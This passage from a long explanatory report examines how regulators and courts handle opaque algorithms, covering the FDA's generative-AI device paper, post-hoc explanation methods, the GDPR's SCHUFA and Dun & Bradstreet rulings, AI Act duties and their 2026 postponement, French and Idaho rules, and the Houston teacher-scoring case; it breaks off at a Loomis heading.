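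The FDA's paper outlines a way to grade a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this idea but asks for refinements. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, the FDA suggests assessing a device's competency with benchmarks and then confirming the results in clinical use.

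Many companies will build devices on another company's general-purpose model, so the paper considers letting the model's developer file details of it with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. These proposals would extend the performance route to language models by giving the FDA more evidence about how a device behaves, without requiring the model to be interpretable.

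The proposals are at an early stage. The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

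A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by using a language model only to write the software. For example, the model could turn published guidelines on kidney disease into explicit rules, each linked to its source. The finished program would have the same inputs and outputs as one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, which lists treatment options from practice guidelines and shows how the patient matches their criteria. The developer would still have to describe how it built and validated the rules. The exemption therefore gives developers a commercial reason to deploy software whose rules people can inspect, at least for decisions that are not urgent and need no images.

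### The case against requiring explanations

Babic and his co-authors argued in *Science* that regulators should not require explanations for medical AI. They objected to post-hoc explanations, which they believed give clinicians a false sense of understanding. Babic and Cohen (2023) develop the argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. Researchers train a model to approximate a real relationship, such as the one between symptoms and disease. A surrogate built to explain that model only approximates it, so its explanation gives the clinician no new information about the disease.

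Babic and Cohen also stress that such an account is not unique. They examine LIME, a widely used tool that explains one prediction at a time. For a given patient, LIME looks for the simple model h that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − h(z)]² + Ω(h),

where f is the black box and the sum runs over invented cases z. The weight π(z) is larger for cases that resemble the patient, and Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity. The person who runs the tool has to choose the weights and the penalty, and mathematics does not determine the right choice.

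Suppose a black box predicts a 10% risk of a complication for patients with a blood pressure of 130, 140, 150 or 160, and a 30% risk for those at 170. LIME is used to explain the prediction for a patient at 150. If it gives equal weight to 140, 150 and 160 and ignores the rest, the best-fitting straight line is flat, so blood pressure appears not to matter. If it gives equal weight to all five values, the line rises by 4 percentage points for every 10 points of blood pressure, so blood pressure appears to matter a good deal. A doctor who received only the second explanation might expect a small reduction in blood pressure to lower the predicted risk, but the prediction would stay at 10%.

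Image software usually comes with a different kind of explanation, a heat map that highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the result. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, The Lancet Digital Health, 2021) criticises these maps, which show only where the important pixels are. A map may highlight part of a lung in a patient whom the software has diagnosed with pneumonia. The radiologist will probably assume that the software relied on the cloudy patch that she noticed there, but it might have responded to the edge of the heart or a quirk of the image in the same area. The paper argues that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, but that thorough testing, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data, protects patients better.

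Medicine already relies on testing in this way. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The comparison with drugs is strongest for a locked model that researchers have tested on patients like those it will be used on. It is weaker for a device cleared after tests on old scans, because regulators would not normally approve a new drug until it has been tested on patients.

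One objection to Babic and Cohen is that an explanation need not reveal the true cause of a decision. They discuss legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's view that people mainly want a decision to be justifiable by the community's rules. On this view, a bank that used a black-box model to refuse an applicant could cite her low income if that would be a legitimate ground for refusal, even if the model relied on something else. US credit law does not allow this, since the notice sent to the applicant must list factors that the lender actually considered.

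Babic and Cohen reply that people use reasons to predict what will happen next. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but gives a different reason, the follower won't slow down at the next cloud, and they may collide. Similarly, a clinician needs to know what her software responds to in order to predict when it will fail. Babic and Cohen accept that judges may be unable to identify their own motives. But developers can choose a model whose reasons people can read, so the law can reasonably expect more of them.

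### The reply from advocates of interpretable models

This argument does not apply to interpretable models, which Babic and Cohen recommend where appropriate. They warn that some of the most accurate algorithms have no interpretable version, and want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly instead of accepting post-hoc explanations as a way to avoid it. Rudin shares their view of post-hoc explanations but expects interpretable models to lose less accuracy.

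*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example in favour of inspecting models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers decided against using the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

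Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because asthma patients did survive more often in those records. A trial in which the model decided who stayed in hospital could have exposed it, but only by putting patients at risk. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate, visible effect for each factor and for some pairs of factors, so doctors could find and correct the effect of asthma. This is an advantage over testing alone, but it depends on a reader who knows enough about pneumonia to find the rule suspicious.

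Advocates have also tried to extend interpretability to images. *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that compares parts of a new mammogram with stored examples of how the edge of a lump can look. A radiologist can see which examples the network used and disagree with the match, but cannot follow how it calculated the similarity, so the model is only partly interpretable. It is not exempt from review in any case, because it analyses images.

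### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this assumption with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

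Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions. Three of those predictions came from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. With the biased model, the maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have alerted the clinicians.

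Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps prevented little of that harm. The difference between the groups with and without heat maps was about 2 points and not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from the heat maps helping by 7 points to their hurting by almost 3. This is good evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but weaker evidence about the exemption, which excludes image analysis and expects clinicians to receive studies and guidelines that they can read for themselves.

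A readable model may not solve the problem either. In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), about 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version used two facts about each apartment. Those shown the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output. But when the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment, people who could see its formula were less likely to correct it, apparently because the extra information distracted them. Clinicians have more expertise and more at stake, so they might do better, but a developer can claim the FDA's exemption without having tested whether they do.

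## European Union: the right to an explanation and the AI Act

A person in the European Union who is refused a loan by a fully automated decision can demand an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people this right in every industry, so it also covers phone contracts and job applications. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that build or use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. Much more is known about how the GDPR works in practice, because courts have applied it to real refusals and Germany's dominant credit agency has moved to a score that people can calculate themselves. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so there are only predictions about how firms and authorities will respond.

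### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask the firm for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

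Neither article mentions an explanation, although recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties of their own.

Scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that it would in effect do so. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not, partly because legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general, which a firm can do before it decides anything, and explaining a particular decision afterwards, and they read Article 15 as requiring only the first. A refused loan applicant would learn that the lender looks at balances and credit history,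 but not that her balances were the reason she was refused. Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is meaningful only if people can use it, and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

The dispute reached the EU's highest court in a case about SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and a broad outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied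 information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that when lenders rely on a score so heavily, calculating it is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would have to explain the score but would generally lack the information to do so, while SCHUFA could explain it but would not have to.

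US law requires the lender to explain why it refused credit, while European law puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the credit score was produced. The European approach could also help address US insurance regulators' concerns about opaque vendor scores, at least where the score effectively determines the outcome.

The judgment also treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so a scoring company needs a legal basis even if nobody complains. The German court doubted that Germany's existing scoring rules provided one. Germany has since added § 37a to its data protection law, effective November 2026. vzbv describes the new section as the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring.

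The ruling leaves some uncertainty about which decisions it covers. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders depend on the score. A lender that gives real weight to other evidence might fall outside the ruling, and applicants cannot tell which lenders do this. vzbv has therefore proposed a law under which credit scores would in principle count as decisive for any company that uses them. The Court's reasoning could also apply to software that ranks job applicants, if recruiters nearly always follow the ranking. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on its consequences for AI, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

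### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman called CK a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal impossible to understand. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that it had done enough, so CK took the case back to court.

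The Vienna court asked an expert what CK needed. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Apart from those other scores, the information would fit on a page for the four-line scorecard at the start of this report, but would take hundreds of diagrams for a model of five hundred boosted trees.

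In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the academic dispute by holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result in their own case. Its reasoning was close to Selbst and Powles's. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of her data the company used and how. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself. A company cannot refuse to give an explanation on the ground that its system is too complicated.

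The judgment answers part of Rudin's criticism that the GDPR leaves unclear whether an explanation must be complete or faithful. The explanation need not be complete, but the words "actually applied" are hard to reconcile with a surrogate model that relies on different facts from the original. The judgment also gives interpretable models a modest advantage, because a company with a short points table can probably hand over the table with the person's points marked, while a company with a black box has to produce a separate account and make sure it is accurate.

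### Explaining a decision by changing the facts

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

In the earlier example, the applicant with high balances and a short credit history had an estimated risk of 15%, against a limit of 8%. The lender can truthfully tell her that either low balances or a long history would have been enough for approval, which she could not have learned from her Shapley values. The lender can work this out without understanding its model, by running it again with one fact changed at a time.

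With hundreds of inputs, a great many different changes could reverse a refusal, so the lender needs a way to choose. A common method is to look for the smallest change, which means finding the facts x′ that minimise

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 8%,

where x stands for the applicant's real facts, f is the model and d measures the size of the change. Someone has to define d. If the lender treats paying off a card as a smaller change than three more years of credit history, the applicant hears about her balances. If it treats the extra years as smaller, she hears about her history, which she can do nothing about for now. Shapley values involve a similar choice of reference group, but a counterfactual is easier to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter the changed facts and see whether the answer is right.

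A counterfactual, however, describes only one person's case. It does not show the applicant how the model treats other people, and a regulator could not reconstruct the model from the letter she receives. It may also stop being true when the lender updates the model, so it is most useful when the model does not change. A legal requirement to provide counterfactuals therefore helps applicants but puts very little pressure on lenders to abandon black boxes.

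### Trade secrets and the limits of individual complaints

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. The Court of Justice ruled that trade secrets can limit what a person is told but do not justify withholding everything. If a company considers the information protected, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

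Someone other than the company can therefore check the explanation against the secret material. This matters because CK could not find out on her own whether Dun & Bradstreet's account was true. But the check happens only after a dispute and covers one person's score rather than the whole model.

The process is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the European judgment in February 2025, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract, so the right's main effect probably depends on whether companies change their practices for everyone.

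### What changed at SCHUFA

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that awards points for each of twelve criteria (Biallo, 2026), whereas the previous method used 250 (IamExpat, *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*). People can see the criteria and calculate their score themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA had also been showing consumers a "basic score" that differed from the one it gave to businesses (BIIA, 2025), so even a perfect explanation of the basic score would have described a number that lenders did not use. Consumers and businesses now see the same score.

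SCHUFA thus replaced a secret model with something very like a public scorecard. The court rulings may well have made secrecy less attractive, but the evidence that they were the main reason for the change is weak. SCHUFA's methods had attracted criticism for years, and the company may have wanted to improve its reputation. It also went further than the Court required, since the judgment in the Austrian case does not oblige companies to publish their scoring rules.

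Complaints continued under the new score. vzbv analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some people's ratings had dropped from excellent to acceptable although their finances had not changed, and SCHUFA gave only general replies when they asked why. One man wrote to ask for information and a correction and received no answer. Another wanted to correct the recorded age of his address, and SCHUFA asked him for an official certificate that he would have to pay for. Members of the Bundestag have also asked the government about the changed ratings.

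Other people knew the criteria and objected to them. They lost points for moving house, switching to a cheaper bank or never having needed a credit card. One man had no debts and more than €300,000 in available funds, but still received a score that he thought damaged him. Another asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Selbst and Barocas would call such criteria readable but nonintuitive. Some people said they now felt unable to change providers in case it lowered their score, a drawback of publishing the rules that keeping them secret would have partly avoided.

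These were particularly striking cases, and vzbv warns that they do not show how common such problems are. They are still evidence that a readable score can leave people dissatisfied with both the service and the rules. vzbv wants agencies to be required to disclose how strongly each factor affected a person's score, and in which direction.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The AI Act covers the system as well as the decision. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment or deciding who receives public benefits. Some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four articles bear most directly on whether anyone can understand the system.

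| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11: documentation | Provider | Record how the system works and how it meets the Act's requirements, for authorities to check |
| 13: transparency | Provider | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| 14: human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it and override it |
| 86: explanation | Deployer | Tell an affected person, on request, what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

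Suppose a software company sells a bank a credit model made of boosted trees. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the company must describe the model's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the tests. Under Article 13, the model must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover the model's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, give information that helps the bank explain the output.

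Article 14 requires a design that enables the loan officers to understand the model's limits, interpret its estimates and disregard them when necessary. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

If a bank refuses a loan applicant, Article 86 of the AI Act gives her a right to clear and meaningful explanations. Douglas (2025) compares its wording with the GDPR's in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*. The GDPR right applies only if a computer made the decision alone, whereas Article 86 also applies if a loan officer based the decision on the model's output. But she may learn less about the model under Article 86. The bank might write that the model put her risk at 15%, that the limit was 8% and that the officer saw no reason to depart from that limit. This describes the model's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining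 why the model arrived at 15%. No court has yet decided whether such a letter would satisfy Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will remain the main source of explanations for fully automated refusals.

The software company must assess whether the model complies before selling it, but it can do this itself. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. Authorities can demand the documentation later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Self-assessment is a much weaker check before use than the ECB's approval of capital models.

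### Whether the Act bans black boxes

Most readers of the Act conclude that it does not ban black-box models. In a 2023 paper on explainable AI and the draft Act, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues argued that the draft neither prohibited opaque models nor required post-hoc explanation tools, and relied instead on documentation and human oversight.

The final wording of the AI Act supports the view that high-risk models don't all have to be interpretable in themselves. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency, which leaves room for different technologies. Article 14 mentions the interpretation tools available to the people overseeing a system, which would be odd if every high-risk model had to be readable without them. The 2026 amendments also list the technologies that outside assessors can apply to certify, with one code for expert systems and other rule-based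 AI and another for generative AI systems, whose workings nobody can trace from input to output. Legislators are unlikely to have provided for certifying generative AI if they believed the Act excluded it from every high-risk use.

The opposing reading is that Article 13 in effect limits which models can be used, although it contains no ban. Douglas, a biomedical ethicist, considers post-hoc explanations unreliable, as Rudin does, and concludes that a right to an explanation is feasible only if the model is interpretable. Douglas argues from this that legislators should restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models, but the same premise also supports a stricter reading of the current law. If a bank has only an unreliable explanation of an output, the software company has arguably not enabled the bank to interpret it, and the model fails Article 13.

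However, the factual premise is too broad, since some explanation tools passed the FinRegLab and Stanford tests on credit models. The evidence for heat maps of medical images is less encouraging. The strict reading is therefore most plausible where nobody has a tested way to explain the output. A company selling a credit model could probably comply by supplying a good tool and evidence that it works.

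Douglas also objects to computers making decisions based on predictions of outcomes that depend partly on a person's own choices, such as whether she repays a car loan or drops out of university. On this view, interpretable models are no better, and the four-line scorecard is as unacceptable as the trees. Powerful models could still support human decision-makers, for instance by showing them how they and their colleagues decided similar cases.

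### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law generally known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed them.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
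| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed |

The first two rows include Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 belongs to another chapter and has no special date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones. A bank could therefore argue that it has nothing to explain under Article 86 until December 2027. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates or definitions.

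The delay also enlarges a permanent exemption. A high-risk system released before the relevant start date has to meet the Act's requirements only if its design later changes significantly. According to the omnibus, once one unit is on the market, the exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If the software company releases its credit model in November 2027, it can keep selling that model unchanged without ever meeting Articles 11, 13 and 14. This gives it a reason to release the model early and then avoid changing the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

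The omnibus changed little in the four duties. It left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 untouched. For the documentation in Article 11, it let slightly larger companies, which EU law calls small mid-caps, use the simplified form that small companies could already use. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo considers the Act's demands excessive and had hoped for real cuts.

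The omnibus makes larger changes for products. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where other EU product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14. This could affect medical devices, among other products. The omnibus also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Protection must not fall in either case, but the final rules do not exist yet.

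### Standards still to come

Parliament and the Council attributed the delay mainly to the lack of technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards matter because the Act is general. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. A standard on transparency could therefore settle in practice whether a credit model with a Shapley tool satisfies Article 13, before any court considers the question.

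The Commission originally asked Europe's standards organisations to deliver the standards by April 2025. In July 2026 the omnibus still described them as delayed and called on the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits with product laws, and guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems after release. It must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the duties on documentation, transparency and oversight, but the omnibus gives no deadline for those guidelines.

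European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) projects that the Act will take full effect in 2028. Separate duties for general-purpose models already apply. A company designing a credit model today has to choose between a scorecard and boosted trees without knowing what evidence Article 13 will require for the trees.

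## Courts and public agencies: limits on algorithms the state cannot explain

The GDPR applies to public agencies in the EU as well as companies, but constitutional and administrative law can further restrict the agencies' algorithms. Defendants cannot choose a different court the way rejected borrowers can try another lender. In the best-known US cases, a government bought a tool from a company that kept it secret. Courts in both France and the United States have been strictest when an algorithm decides a case by itself and more lenient when it only informs an official.

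### France: no self-revising algorithms

In May 2018 a group of senators asked France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, to strike down part of a data protection law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that agencies would stop judging each person's situation, and that an agency with a self-learning algorithm might not know which rules it had applied. The court upheld this part of the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). It reasoned that the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the agency had set in advance, so the agency was not giving up its power to make them.

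An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. Suppose a benefits office has a model that retrains itself every night. On Tuesday the model might refuse an applicant whom it would have accepted on Monday, under a rule that no official has seen. The office could use a locked model and have officials check each new version before release. The ECB's guide recommends something similar for banks' capital models.

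A locked black box may still fail another requirement, that the agency understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it processed her case. This wording comes from *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), by the member of parliament who steered the bill. An office that used five hundred boosted trees could approve every new version, but it would struggle to explain a single refusal in detail. It is unclear whether Shapley values would meet this requirement.

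The court relied on two other safeguards. If an agency can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing certain official secrets, such as defence secrets, it may not rely on that algorithm alone. If someone appeals a decision to the agency, an official must reconsider the case without relying solely on the algorithm.

According to the Assemblée nationale, an earlier law already required agencies, under certain conditions, to publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. A decision made with an algorithm must also carry a notice saying so. French officials use the word "algorithm" broadly. *Contrôle des algorithmes et droit du contentieux administratif français* (Guglielmi, 2023) quotes a 1989 order that refers to solving a problem through a defined series of elementary operations, which describes a points table as well as a neural network.

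### What French university applicants can find out

French universities have recruited students through a national platform, Parcoursup, since 2018. The computer scientist Claire Mathieu, who helped set it up, writes in the French computing journal *1024* (2023) that the platform is based on the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a standard method for matching two groups by preference.

Suppose a law course and a medicine course each have one place. The law course ranks the applicants Ana, Ben, Chloé, and the medicine course ranks them Ana, Chloé, Ben. Both courses offer Ana a place. If she accepts law, medicine offers its place to Chloé, and Ben gets nothing. Ben can get a complete explanation of the platform's result, because each place went to someone the course had ranked above him. The ministry has also published the platform's code.

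But Ben will probably want to know why the medical program ranked him below Chloé. Explaining the platform's algorithm would not tell him, because the platform takes the rankings from the universities, some of which use their own algorithms to sort applications. US insurance regulators have the same problem with scores that come from vendors.

A national students' union went to court to obtain the algorithms universities used in admissions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes the dispute, which concerned a 2018 law that gave universities special treatment. The Conseil accepted that universities could keep the algorithms themselves confidential, partly because they could not base their decisions on an algorithm alone. But after each admissions round, every university must publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied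 on algorithms. Ben could therefore learn that his science marks counted in his application to study medicine, but perhaps not how much.

Human involvement thus reduces what an agency has to disclose, so agencies have a reason to keep a person in the process even if that person does little. A report published by Vie publique, a French government information site, describes persistent problems of this kind. Court rulings and academic research have raised doubts about what officials contribute to "partially automated" decisions and about the explanations people receive. The SCHUFA judgment reduces this problem under the GDPR because its test is how heavily the decision-maker relies on a score.

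### Idaho: opening bail tools to inspection

Many US courts use risk assessment tools to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The tools estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Idaho was the first state to pass a law specifically promoting transparency in these tools, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The law took effect on 1 July 2019.

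*Idaho Statutes § 19-1910. Pretrial risk assessment tools*, available on FindLaw, lets the public inspect, audit and test all the documents and data that a tool's builder used to make or validate it. If a court has considered the tool in a criminal case, the defendant may review every calculation behind their score. Neither the builder nor the user may invoke trade secrets to withhold the builder's material in a criminal or civil case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a court or authority weighs trade secrets case by case.

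The law does not require a readable model. A company could comply by publishing a model made of five hundred boosted trees, along with its training data. Disclosure would still help the defence, because an expert could rerun the model and test it. The law covers only tools that make recommendations about bail and release, so it does not apply to a score used in sentencing.

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) went further and would have banned these tools until tests had shown them to be "free of bias". A tool would have had to predict equally well for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, with balanced error rates. This standard is hard to meet. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a tool gives a high-risk rating to 70% of the people who will be rearrested and 20% of those who won't.

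| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk and rearrested | 280 | 140 |
| Rated high-risk but not rearrested | 120 | 160 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that proved right | 70% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a high-risk rating is much less reliable for group B. If the builder adjusted the tool to make the ratings equally reliable, the error rates would have to differ, because the groups have different rates of rearrest. Only a perfect tool could avoid this. If "predict successfully" refers to the reliability of the ratings, almost no tool could have passed.

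The final law has no bias test. Its ban on trade secret claims is wider than the one in the original bill, which covered only criminal cases, and it adds the defendant's right to see the calculations. Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* shows the section still in the 2026 code. The section sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check compliance, so enforcement depends largely on defence lawyers and researchers who ask for the material and can analyse it.

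### Houston: teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district used a secret score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that compares the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

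Teacher Gain Index = value-added score ÷ standard error.

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands. With a standard error of 1.5, a score of −3.02 gives an index of −2.01 and the lowest rating, while a score of −2.98 gives −1.99 and the rating above it. An expert for the teachers said two such results were not meaningfully different.

The district wanted to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on progress towards that goal. The teachers' union and individual teachers sued in 2014, arguing that the district could not dismiss people based on scores they could not check. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and most of the teachers had a property interest in their jobs.

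In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let this claim proceed. SAS treated its scoring program as a trade secret and refused to show it even to the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than a teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score therefore needed the data behind every teacher's score.

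The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have the samples retested. They could question the laboratory's director and learn about its general methods, but an appeals court held that this was not enough. Houston's teachers had likewise received a general description of EVAAS but had no way to test their own results.

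The judge did not order SAS to reveal its program. The judge wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. A vendor that keeps its algorithm secret may therefore lose government customers.

The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way to judge them. The judge held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", even if these produce only marginal results. The successful claim concerned only whether SAS had used the right data and calculated the score correctly by its own method. A published formula that measured teaching badly could have survived the challenge, and so could a model too complex for anyone to follow, if a teacher's expert could rerun it on the full data. The ruling therefore supports a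 right to check a calculation more than a right to an interpretable model.

The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, during the case, but was still considering using such scores again. The parties settled before trial, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. The national teachers' union, the AFT, reports in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to dismiss a teacher based on value-added scores that she could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 in legal costs. The local union's president said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That is the union's own account, but it shows how a duty to let people check a score can in practice stop an agency from using it.

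### Loomis: a secret score with warnings

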